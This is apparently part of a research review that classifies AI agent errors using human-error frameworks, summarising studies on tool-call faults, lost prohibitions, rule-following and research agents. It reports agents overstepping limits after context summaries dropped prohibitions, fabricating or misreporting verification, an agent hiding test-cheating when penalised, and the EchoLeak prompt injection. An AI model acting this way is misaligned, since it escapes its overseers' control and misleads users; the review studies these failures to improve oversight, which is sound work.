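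Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, extend the comparison with people by proposing an agent counterpart for each of the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error. Fatigue becomes having more context than the agent can process, distraction becomes an input that leads it to neglect a policy, and complacency becomes relying on training when newer information is available. These conditions make errors more likely, so they can supplement the levels but not replace them. Some of the analogies are also loose, since an overloaded agent may recover as soon as someone shortens the text it has to process, whereas a tired nurse needs rest.

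They also point out that a small change in a model's input can greatly change its output. This is a problem for any scheme that treats two situations as the same because they look alike to a person. They recommend looking beyond the individual agent to the system around it, as Reason did for doctors.

The systems view does not have to involve errors at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or late, or fails to take it at all. The analyst then works out how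 each unsafe action could occur.

Barrett and colleagues stress that a hazard can arise even when every component works as intended. Suppose the shop's refund agent applies the thirty-day limit correctly, but nobody has connected the agent to the list of recalled products. Someone coding the trajectory by level would find no error, because the agent could not have known about the recall, whereas a systems analyst would notice the missing connection. Systems analysis is therefore better for identifying which actions could do harm. The levels are useful afterwards, for asking why an agent took a harmful action when it had the information to avoid it.

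### A coding procedure

Yes-or-no questions make it easier to see where coders disagree. *AgentRx* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failed runs, uses a short checklist of such questions for each failure category. A similar checklist can turn Reason's definitions into a procedure for coding trajectories, although nobody has yet tested the version below.

The coder takes one step at a time, where a step is an action or a factual claim that the agent reports or relies on, and asks these questions in order:

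1. Was the step wrong, given what the agent had available at that moment? If not, it is not an error, even if it turned out badly.
2. Does the record show that the agent recognised a rule or instruction against the step before taking it? If so, code a *violation*, and note whether it was habitual, needed to finish the job or a response to something new.
3. Did the step depart from the agent's own plan, as its earlier messages and actions establish it? If so, code a *skill-based error*. It is a slip if the agent did the wrong thing, and a lapse if it left out a step or lost track of something it had clearly taken up.
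4. Did a known procedure cover the situation, or did the agent follow a familiar rule that it had stated? If so, code a *rule-based mistake*, and note whether the agent misapplied a good rule, applied a bad one or failed to apply a good one.
5. Did the agent work out its own diagnosis or plan because no procedure fitted? If so, code a *knowledge-based mistake*.

If the record does not support a yes to any of questions 2 to 5, the coder marks the error as undetermined. For every yes, the coder notes the trajectory entry that supports it.

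The order matters because the categories can overlap. An agent following a written procedure may type the wrong file name, which is a slip even though a rule applied. The question about plans therefore has to come before the one about procedures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a similar category, "action mismatch", for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. The question about violations comes earlier still, because an agent can knowingly break a rule while carrying out its plan exactly as intended.

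The first question is meant to limit hindsight, which Hollnagel and Woods saw as a basic flaw in judgements of error. It is based on *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which judges a step by the evidence the agent had at the time. That study also counts a decision as an error only if it changes the state of the task and leads away from any path that could still solve it. Those conditions work for finding the step that ruined a run, but they would exclude many slips that an agent can easily correct.

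Limiting hindsight also means that coders will find fewer knowledge-based errors than they would using Reason's definition. An agent facing a new fault may test a sensible theory that turns out to be false. Reason regarded such trials as an unavoidable source of error in new situations, but coders will not count them under the first question. They could record reasonable failed trials separately to show how much difference this makes.

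To estimate error rates as well as each level's share of errors, coders would need to sample correct steps and sort them by whether a procedure covered the situation.

### The Azure SDK session

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) singles out two errors in a recorded session of a coding agent working on Azure SDK for Java, a set of Microsoft software tools for programs that use the company's cloud services. The session comes from a dataset of 635,886 sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, described in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026).

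About five minutes and nineteen seconds in, at entry 51 of the log, the agent tried to read a script. The read failed because the agent used a path with an extra directory in it, even though an earlier search had located the file. Three minutes later, at entry 156, the agent reported that the project lacked a step to set up authenticated access to npm, a service that distributes software packages. The agent had already inspected source code that contained this step in the correct place, before the installation command.

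Yan and colleagues label the failed read an action error, meaning an invalid action or one that violates a necessary precondition. They label the report a state error, meaning a factual claim that the evidence in the trace contradicts. An agent could make either error through habit, a misapplied rule or poor reasoning, so the labels don't establish the level, and the codes that follow are an interpretation.

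The failed read is most naturally a slip. Opening the script was a reasonable plan, but the agent entered a path that was wrong given the search result available to it. Nothing in Yan and colleagues' account suggests that it knowingly broke a rule.

A second coder might disagree if the agent had written that scripts in such projects usually sit in the extra directory. The error would then count as a rule-based mistake, because the agent would have applied a familiar rule in the wrong place. Someone using the definition in *Locating Hidden Failures* would record no error, because a failed attempt to read a file changes nothing.

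The false report is harder to code. If the agent noted the npm setup when it read the source and later wrote as though it were absent, the error is a lapse. If it never registered the setup, the error is not a lapse. It may instead have matched the symptoms to a common cause of failed installations and ignored the evidence against that cause, which would be a rule-based mistake. Or it may have been diagnosing an unfamiliar failure and missed a relevant fact, which would be a knowledge-based mistake.

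The published description does not show which of these happened. Under the procedure, the coder would search the log between the inspection of the source and entry 156, looking first for any sign that the agent had taken up the setup step, then for a rule it followed, and then for a diagnosis of its own. If none of these appeared, the coder would record "undetermined". Guessing would leave fewer cases undetermined, but the totals would then partly reflect the coders' own theories of how agents fail.

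### Measuring agreement between coders

Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance, which is higher when one label is very common:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders classify 100 errors as follows.

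| | B: skill-based | B: rule-based | B: knowledge-based | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skill-based | 42 | 5 | 3 | 50 |
| A: rule-based | 5 | 17 | 8 | 30 |
| A: knowledge-based | 3 | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on 42 + 17 + 9 = 68 errors, so pₒ is 0.68. Each coder uses the labels in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so pₑ is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Kappa is therefore 0.30 / 0.62, or about 0.48, close to the 0.49 for anaesthetists in real working conditions.

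These hypothetical coders often disagree about whether a mistake is rule-based or knowledge-based. If they merge the two kinds, they agree on 84 errors, chance agreement rises to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.68. Researchers with results like these could reasonably report how many errors were slips or lapses and how many were mistakes, but they should be wary of dividing the mistakes further.

High raw agreement can also be misleading. If both coders call 90 of 100 errors skill-based and agree on 86 of the 100, kappa is only 0.22, because chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement. Agent studies could easily have this problem if skill-based errors make up as large a share as they did in the pilots' reports.

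Annotators can agree well on some features of trajectories. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked the evidence and finalised them. Working from the same draft may have raised their agreement, since both could accept a plausible label that neither would have chosen alone.

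Reasons for failure seem harder to label. *ATBench* (2026) asked three graduate students to classify 50 unsafe trajectories independently and compared their answers with the benchmark's final labels. They matched the label for how the agent failed in 60 to 72 per cent of cases, and averaged about 85 per cent for both the source of the risk and the type of harm. These are raw percentages, so they are not directly comparable with a kappa. The calligraphy firm reported a kappa of 0.59 for a coarse distinction between failures that more knowledge would have fixed and those it would not, and could not defend a finer one.

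The best test of coding by level would have coders work without a shared draft and would report a separate kappa for each question. Low agreement on the first question would mean the coders disagree about what counts as an error. Low agreement only on the fourth would suggest they need a clearer definition of a known procedure.

### What the records must contain

Coders need the agent's instructions, everything it read, its messages and actions in order, the results its tools returned, any visible reasoning, and the model's version and settings. A table in the paper by Ezell and colleagues links prompts to system and contextual causes of an incident, but not to cognitive errors. Coders need the prompts to classify cognitive errors by level too, because without them they can't tell whether a rule applied or whether the agent had been told to break it.

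Few public records meet this standard. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assembled 695 incidents from two public databases. But Ezell and colleagues found that such databases, which rely on published reports and voluntary submissions, lack the necessary activity logs. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked 4.1 million automated runs on GitHub to about 563,000 archives of execution logs, roughly one for every seven runs, and describes the logs as partial observations. Even in the AgentLogs data, which include intermediate reasoning, only 86 of the 209 sessions that Yan and colleagues newly reviewed met their requirements for a complete sequence. The sessions easiest to code may not be typical.

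Without enough records, a coder may not be able to tell an error from a violation. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. The public account doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

Visible reasoning might settle such cases, but only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues, citing work from 2023, warn that it does not always do so. They also cite an OpenAI study in which an agent's reasoning openly described a plan to cheat on a test. The study found that penalising such reasoning could lead models to hide the behaviour.

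If the visible reasoning is unreliable, several of the codes become less reliable too. An action that contradicts a stated plan may not be a slip, because the plan may never have guided the action. A long diagnosis may only justify a choice the model would have made anyway. And if an agent breaks a rule without mentioning it, coders can't infer that it failed to recognise the rule. They would then undercount violations by coding some as slips or rule-based mistakes.

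Experiments can provide evidence independent of the agent's own account. With the right model version, settings and files, an investigator could restart the Azure session just before entry 156, repeat the line that shows the npm setup, and run the agent many times. If the agent kept reporting the setup as missing, a lapse would be an unlikely explanation. If the false report disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because a reminder could correct a mistaken diagnosis as well as restore a lost fact. The calligraphy firm used a similar method when it replayed real failures with and without the relevant rule.

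Such experiments take too much work to run on every error. As an easier check, coders can classify a sample of errors twice, once with the agent's visible reasoning and once without it. If the two classifications of an error differ, the one made with the reasoning depends on the agent's own account, and a study should report such cases separately.

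## What goes wrong in routine steps and in following known rules?

Agents often get ordinary tool calls wrong. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair bugs in software projects. Software flagged calls that looked faulty, and two people checked each one against the files as they were when the call was made. About 8 per cent of the calls (9,595 of 120,801) either did not fit the tool's format or relied on something that did not exist, such as a missing file or an undefined function.

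At least one such call occurred in 47 per cent of failed runs and 32 per cent of successful ones. Part of the gap comes from length, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16. The error rates per call were closer, at 8.2 per cent in failed runs and 6.2 per cent in successful ones.

None of these researchers sorted errors by Rasmussen's levels, so every level assigned below is an interpretation.

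### Tool calls that do not fit

Some of the faulty tool calls are clearly slips. In one, the agent meant to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file for a word, but the tool takes the argument after the word as a file name, so it looked for a file called "100".

An agent that imports a module from a folder it has never listed is making a rule-based mistake rather than a slip, because it is guessing from how such projects usually look. If it tried the import because that was the quickest way to find out whether the module was there, there may be no error at all. Shan and colleagues did not separate these cases from slips, so their 8 per cent overstates the rate of slips among the faults they looked for.

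Inventing a missing value is also more than a slip. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes tests in which users left out a detail that a tool required, and models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. This resembles Reason's under-specification, but the plan itself was wrong because it should have included asking the user.

*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests agents with unfamiliar tools. GPT-5 left out required values 8.7 times per task at one level of difficulty, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times per task at a harder one. These errors are weak evidence about an agent's routine performance, because an agent using unfamiliar tools, like a person using an unfamiliar machine, is not working from routine.

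Agents also make slips when working with correct results. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT 4.1, GPT 4.1 mini and o3 on five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed. One agent gathered the right handling times for a set of customer cases and then miscalculated their average. When the researchers gave the model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right.

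Of the 53 GPT 4.1 failures that Song and colleagues analysed, 14 were errors in processing information the agent already had, such as comparing prices or sorting flights. They attribute these errors to the large amount of other text in the model's input. That explanation is consistent with these errors being slips, because the model could do the task and had planned to do it.

### Repeated and missing steps

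Models failed most often by skipping a step in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 580 office and customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the tool calls of six models with a reference sequence. Omitted calls made up 36 to 57 per cent of each model's failures, repeated calls 20 to 32 per cent, and calls in the wrong order no more than 4.4 per cent.

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models omit calls, while weaker ones choose badly or repeat themselves. GPT-OSS-120B does not fit this pattern, since it was among the lower scorers and 55 per cent of its failures were omissions.

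These omissions may not be lapses, since an agent that creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts may never have planned to check. Comparing the agent's actions with a reference sequence cannot show whether it had planned to.

Repetition is easier to recognise. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a coding agent that issued the same search three times in a row, like a person who loses their place and repeats a step. After the software added a short reminder to the search results, the agent moved on to running tests.

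One study covered 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. When the software correctly warned an agent about a longer unproductive stretch, the agent really changed course 62 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of help. Brief reminders worked best overall, but the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. A reminder can also work by making an agent drop a bad strategy, so its success does not prove that the agent had forgotten something.

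An agent can also lose track of which folder it is in. In *Aegis*, this caused 23 per cent of GPT 4.1's file-system failures, 29 per cent of GPT 4.1 mini's and 10 per cent of o3's. These failures are lapses, because the agents had changed folders themselves and then acted as if they were somewhere else. When Song and colleagues made the tool report the new folder after every move, GPT 4.1's failures of this kind fell from three to one.

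### A forgotten prohibition

The most serious lapses involve instructions about what not to do. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long runs the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The summary can include the goal and the progress but leave out a prohibition, in which case the agent keeps working toward the goal with no record of what it must not do.

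In one test from *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent must inspect a failed software deployment and prepare a plan for returning to an earlier version, but must not carry out the plan. If a trial run fails, the agent must report the problem and wait for the release owner. The trial run does fail, and the agent gains access to a tool that changes the live system.

In one run, the summary included the goal, the failed trial and the fact that a direct return was possible, and hy4-preview changed the live system at its next step. In another run, the summary also repeated the prohibition, and the same model asked the release owner for permission.

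The researchers built 16 tasks of this kind, including email, refunds and account suspensions, and ran five models on them in a simulated environment. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and nobody tried to trick it. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something, which the simulator recorded automatically. Thinking about the action, or attempting it and being stopped, did not count.

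The first experiment independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary dropped the prohibitions, and whether a tool for the forbidden action was available. Five models each ran six tasks five times under all eight combinations of these conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines urgent and non-urgent runs, so each cell covers 300 runs.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
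|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Prohibitions dropped | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column are expected because an agent cannot take an action that no tool offers. When the action was available, losing the prohibitions raised the rate by 45.7 percentage points. Urgency mattered much less, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent overall when the prohibitions were gone and the action was available. One model did slightly better with urgency.

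A second experiment used ten new urgent tasks in which the forbidden action was available. The agents took that action in 62 per cent of 250 runs when the summary omitted the prohibitions, and in none of 250 runs when the original instructions stayed in view. The rate after an omission varied widely by model, from 30 per cent for hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7.

To test whether summarising did harm in some other way, such as by removing useful detail, Ying and colleagues reran four of the ten tasks with summaries that kept the prohibitions. No agent violated a prohibition in 100 runs, whereas agents did so in 87 per cent of the earlier runs of those four tasks, when the summaries omitted the prohibitions. The 87 per cent figure is higher than the 62 per cent figure because the researchers chose tasks with high violation rates, and it is not independent confirmation because it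 comes from the same runs.

Whether this failure is a lapse depends on what counts as the agent. It is a lapse if the agent is the whole system, including the part that writes the summaries, because that system took in the prohibition at the start and later acted as if it were absent. But the model choosing the next step no longer had the prohibition available, so taken alone it made no error, much like a nurse who gives a drug because the handover note omits an allergy. The wider definition is more useful for oversight because the people who deploy an agent are responsible for its summaries as well as its choices.

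Two details in the results would move some cases to another level. In the first experiment, 28 runs broke the prohibition while it was still in view. Because those agents still had the rule, their failures are rule-based mistakes, or violations if the record shows that they recognised it. In a task about abusive accounts, hy4-preview and deepseek-v4-flash were given the same incomplete summary, but hy4-preview asked for approval while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts. Someone who thinks an agent should always ask before such a step could say that deepseek-v4-flash failed to apply a good general rule.

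Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the prohibitions, so their experiments cannot show how often ordinary summaries lose them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in Context Compaction* by placing standing instructions in long histories and compressing the histories with several methods. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived. Even for one model, GPT-5.4-mini, the survival rate ranged from 7 to 98 per cent. Instructions survived more often in shorter histories.

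They also asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing without approval before the software summarised its history, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). Even when the user restated the instruction after the summary, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions, which forgetting cannot explain.

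In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models, which never broke a rule while it was in view but did so in 30 per cent of runs after their context was summarised once. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the common norms in training, but a company's spending limit exists only in the text they receive.

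Chen also gave models each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7 per cent of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests the quality of the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. But the summaries were very short, and longer ones kept more of the rules.

### A rule lost among other material

An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its instructions. In *Aegis*, the airline agents' instructions included the company's policy on changing bookings, which depended on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. Breaches of such rules accounted for 21 per cent of GPT 4.1's airline failures, 42 per cent of GPT 4.1 mini's and 50 per cent of o3's. These percentages are based on few cases, with only three breaches for GPT 4.1.

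Some agents broke the policy by changing bookings it protected, and others by telling customers they could not have an upgrade they were entitled to. Yet when Song and colleagues presented the rules without the surrounding material, the models applied them correctly, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the breaches. This resembles the case of Reason's doctor in the flu epidemic.

These failures are rule-based because a known procedure covered the case and the agent either did not apply it or applied it wrongly. An individual run could instead be a lapse, if the agent had said it would check whether the booking could be changed and then left out the check, or a violation, if it had noted that the policy forbade the change and made it anyway to satisfy the customer. The label in *Aegis* covers all of these cases because it is based on whether the agent's behaviour followed the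 policy, not on what the agent had acknowledged.

### A rule stated and then not followed

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to find out whether agents follow rules they have just written down. Before each move, the agent had to write its estimate of its chance of winning (its equity), the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand divided by the size of the pot once the player has paid. The rule was:

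- fold if equity < pot odds
- raise if equity > pot odds + 0.05
- otherwise call

In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The model copied out the rule correctly but then called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

Because the agent wrote everything in fixed lines, a program could compare its decision with the numbers and rule it had stated. A separate simulation estimated the true equity. Haiku made 1,928 decisions with all four lines complete, and 731 differed from the move that followed from the rule and the simulated equity. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 38 per cent, the agent's estimate of equity was far off, and another 29 per cent were close calls. In the remaining 33 per cent, or 218 decisions, the agent's estimate was reasonable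 but its decision contradicted the rule it had just stated.

In 217 of those 218 decisions, Haiku was too cautious and called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Poor arithmetic would probably have produced errors in both directions. Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on how good the hand looked. The share of all decisions that contradicted the stated rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent, so in many cases Haiku could make the comparison but did not act on it.

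The pattern may be specific to certain models. Contradictions of this kind made up only 8.4 per cent of the classifiable errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, which more often misjudged its equity. Putting the rule in the instructions without asking the agent to show its working did not reliably improve any model's play.

The error is more naturally classified as a rule-based mistake than as a slip, because a rule covered the situation and the agent did not apply it. In a slip, the agent would have decided to raise and then called by accident, but Haiku's moves differed from its stated decisions less than 1 per cent of the time.

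This looks more like a violation than the airline runs did, because the agent had just written the rule and then gave a reason for doing something else. But it was a violation only if the agent recognised that its numbers triggered the rule. Haiku wrote that raising was "not justified", so it could have misread the rule or decided to override it. The rule was also simplified, so calling instead of raising may sometimes have been sensible poker.

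### A procedure that does not suit the task

Agents also follow procedures that people have written. Developers package these as "agent skills", which are reusable instructions with examples and checklists. Despite the name, errors in using them are mostly rule-based rather than skill-based, because the agent is following a written procedure.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for failures that such instructions had caused. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding program called OpenCode on two benchmarks with automatic tests, and compared failed and successful runs of the same task, changing only the skill. Because agents vary from run to run, a single pair proves little, so they also read the records for evidence that the skill had led to the failure. Dropping unclear cases reduced 315 candidates to 125. The agent succeeded without a skill in 38 of these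 and with a different skill in the other 87.

The study reports the causes of these 125 failures but not how often skills do harm. In 86, the skill was relevant but led the agent to build part of the work incorrectly, leave part out or run out of time. In 24, the agent put the work in the wrong place, and in 13 it used software that did not match the test environment. Only 2 came from a skill that the agent should not have used for the task.

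One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent calculated a plain ratio, so every value was a hundred times too small. Another task asked for several adjustable settings, including the choice of language model. The agent copied the example in the skill, which did not show how to make that choice adjustable, and left that setting out.

Both fit Reason's account of a strong rule applied in the wrong conditions. When a skill suits most of a task, the agent has little reason to look for the part it does not suit, which may be why clearly irrelevant skills caused so few failures. Some skills may have been bad rules, but the four categories do not separate a bad procedure from a good one applied in the wrong conditions.

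Evidence about the agent's plan could change the level assigned to the failure. If the agent had listed the missing setting among its requirements and then forgotten it, the omission would be a lapse. If it had recognised that the skill did not fit and designed its own solution, a fault in that design would be a knowledge-based mistake. In five of the mismatched settings, the skill relied on a component that did not work there. If the agent had no way to know this beforehand, the first attempt to use it was not an error.

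### What an automatic check catches

Errors are easiest to catch when they conflict with something software can look up. Shan and colleagues built a checker that tests each call before the agent makes it, for example by checking that a file exists. In a test on 2,508 calls from failed runs, 94 per cent of its warnings were correct and it caught 72 per cent of the faulty calls. It caught only 53 per cent of the faulty calls from successful runs, partly because more of them depended on things that appeared while the program was running. The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and agents corrected at least 95 per cent of the calls it flagged.

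On 79 tasks, the checker cut running time by 16 per cent and the amount of text processed by 12 per cent, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before. Most of these faulty calls would have produced an error message anyway, so the checker mainly alerted the agent sooner.

A broader check can also look for missing and unnecessary calls. Naik and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review each call an agent proposed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. These checks depend on a second language model's judgement, so they are not simple.

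Format checks cannot detect a valid but wrong value, such as the wrong city in a weather request, and the resulting answer can look much like a correct one. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted an agent's first call and changed one value to another that the tool would accept. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. When three language models judged the same answers against a description of the task, the measured increase was only 2.5 percentage points.

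A forgotten prohibition also does not show in the agent's messages. In one run by Ying and colleagues, the agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn. But their simulator identified every unauthorised action without using those messages, because it had its own record of what the agent was allowed to do. A tool with the same record could refuse such actions.

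The other remedy is to keep the rule in the agent's context. In Chen's main tests, copying it back after every summary reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. Violations also did not increase when the software kept rules outside the summary, in the permanent system message. Both methods require someone to identify the important rules in advance.

A tool that enforces a rule stops forbidden actions but not mistaken refusals, because an agent that wrongly turns a customer away never calls the tool. Song and colleagues therefore made the airline tool state whether each booking could be changed, as well as reject forbidden changes. After all their improvements, GPT 4.1's information-processing errors fell from 14 to 6 across the five benchmarks, but its rule breaches stayed at 4. These numbers are small and come from the same tasks the researchers had based the improvements on,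 but they give little support to the idea that better tools alone will fix rule-following.

A program can easily catch the poker errors by comparing two numbers, because the agent had to write its estimates and its rule in a fixed form. Agents rarely do this in ordinary work. Asking a language model to read the whole record is a poor substitute. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, the best model working alone, GPT-5.1, was only 18 per cent accurate at attributing failures.

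The failures caused by skills are the most likely to leave work that looks finished. In one, the agent found that a project's copy of a spreadsheet library did not work with the rest of the project's software, so it installed a newer version and tested its code with that. The official test loaded the project's copy and failed. The benchmark caught such errors because somebody had written suitable tests beforehand. Without them, the user who asked for net exports would have received a complete spreadsheet in which every percentage was a hundred times too small.

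## What goes wrong when the situation is new to the agent?

A task that is new to a person may be familiar to a language model, because its training text covers a large share of what people have published. Someone contesting a parking fine for the first time may need an afternoon to work out how, but the model's training text probably included many guides to it. Other tasks are routine for a person but new to an agent, because they depend on facts nobody has published. An office manager knows which of two folders named "final" holds the signed contracts, but an agent has to find out.

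*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 agent runs, reports that agents lacking such local facts often guess how a database is organised instead of looking, or replace something they cannot find with a plausible alternative. These errors are rule-based rather than knowledge-based if the agent applies what is usually true without noticing that the situation is new.

Agents may also struggle with ordinary office work partly because they lack local knowledge. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The tasks may have been hard in other ways too.

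People become familiar with a new task by practising it, but models have only recently begun to do this while in use. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. For earlier models, a task would probably still be nearly as new after several days of practice, unless somebody had written down what the agent learned.

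The studies below do not use Rasmussen's levels, so the levels assigned to their findings are again an interpretation. The situations are new in the sense that the agent had no procedure for deciding which answer to accept or when to abandon an idea.

### Searching, deciding and writing up

Deep-research agents answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading sources and writing up a conclusion. The searching is mostly routine, but a question may combine several conditions that no single page covers, and the agent has to judge when it has enough evidence to answer.

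Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent programs. They divided every run into spans, which are stretches of work on one local aim, such as finding a date. Two language models flagged possible errors, and two human experts checked them against the full record.

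The experts marked a span as an error if the agent adopted, relied on or reported a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its route to the answer. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected.

Errors made up 2.9 per cent of retrieval spans, compared with 60.5 per cent of decision spans and 51.8 per cent of final write-ups. But agents do so much retrieval that it can still contribute many errors, as routine actions do in people.

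The definition of an error explains part of the difference in rates. A search that finds nothing is not an error, but a decision commits the agent to something that can be wrong. A wrong claim also counts again each time the agent relies on it, so a final report that repeats an earlier mistake adds another error span.

One question described a snooker match by its scoring, the year the loser turned professional and the date the referee gained international status. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all these conditions. It then found the year Zhao Xintong turned professional and used it to satisfy the condition about the loser, although Zhao had won. The experts marked four error spans in this run, all on the path that began with the premature choice.

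That choice was a knowledge-based mistake, because the agent had to decide for itself how much evidence was enough. Confusing the winner with the loser looks more like a slip. The error rates for each stage therefore mix levels of cognitive control, so a high error rate at the decision stage doesn't show how often agents make knowledge-based mistakes.

At least one error span occurred in 97.3 per cent of failed runs and 36.9 per cent of successful ones. Across all runs, the share was 67.7 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about half the runs failed and about 500 reached the right answer despite an error.

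In one successful run, the agent had to identify an essay by a historian who had given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A helper agent reported that it had confirmed the seven talks, but the record contained no searches by it. The main agent repeated the claim and named the correct essay. A grader who checked only the answer would have given it full marks, but a user who relied on the claim about the talks for another purpose would have had no evidence for it.

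### Contrary evidence in the record

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that agents could have used to catch their own errors. The study covered 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions. Claude read each run and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

In the 88 runs from the larger dataset, this error occurred a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, 42 per cent of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had carried out, and 11 per cent came from misreading or dropping something the agent had observed.

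In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

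An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The systems responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. People also notice more of their knowledge-based errors than they correct.

However, the sample included only failed runs. A run in which the agent used the contrary evidence in time might well have succeeded, and so been left out. The study therefore cannot show how often agents ignore evidence in general, and it is unsurprising that no correction fully worked. Wang, Feng and colleagues included successful runs, but they did not count corrected mistakes as errors, so their error rates do not measure recovery either.

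Humans also need to check the labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement between Claude and human coders on whether the evidence contradicted the error. But they compared the location of each error with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure, and the two were within one step of each other in 59 per cent of 88 runs. The two sets of labels measure slightly different things, so perfect agreement was not the aim.

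Some of the failures also had a cause outside the agents. In 55 per cent of the 29 runs from a system called Magentic-One, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The agents had made errors in those runs too, but correcting them might not have prevented the failures.

### Comparison with human confirmation bias

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one fitted. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts, only 6 named the correct rule on their first attempt, although 21 eventually found it. People who tested more sets that contradicted their current idea tended to find the rule sooner. *Failing to Falsify* applies the same measure to language models.

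Looking for confirmation sometimes works, however. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-discovery games for language models, draws on work by Klayman and Ha that explains when it fails. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the rule is "any rising numbers". Every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so confirming tests can never expose the mistake. If the guess and the rule are swapped, the set 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it to confirm the guess shows that the guess is wrong.

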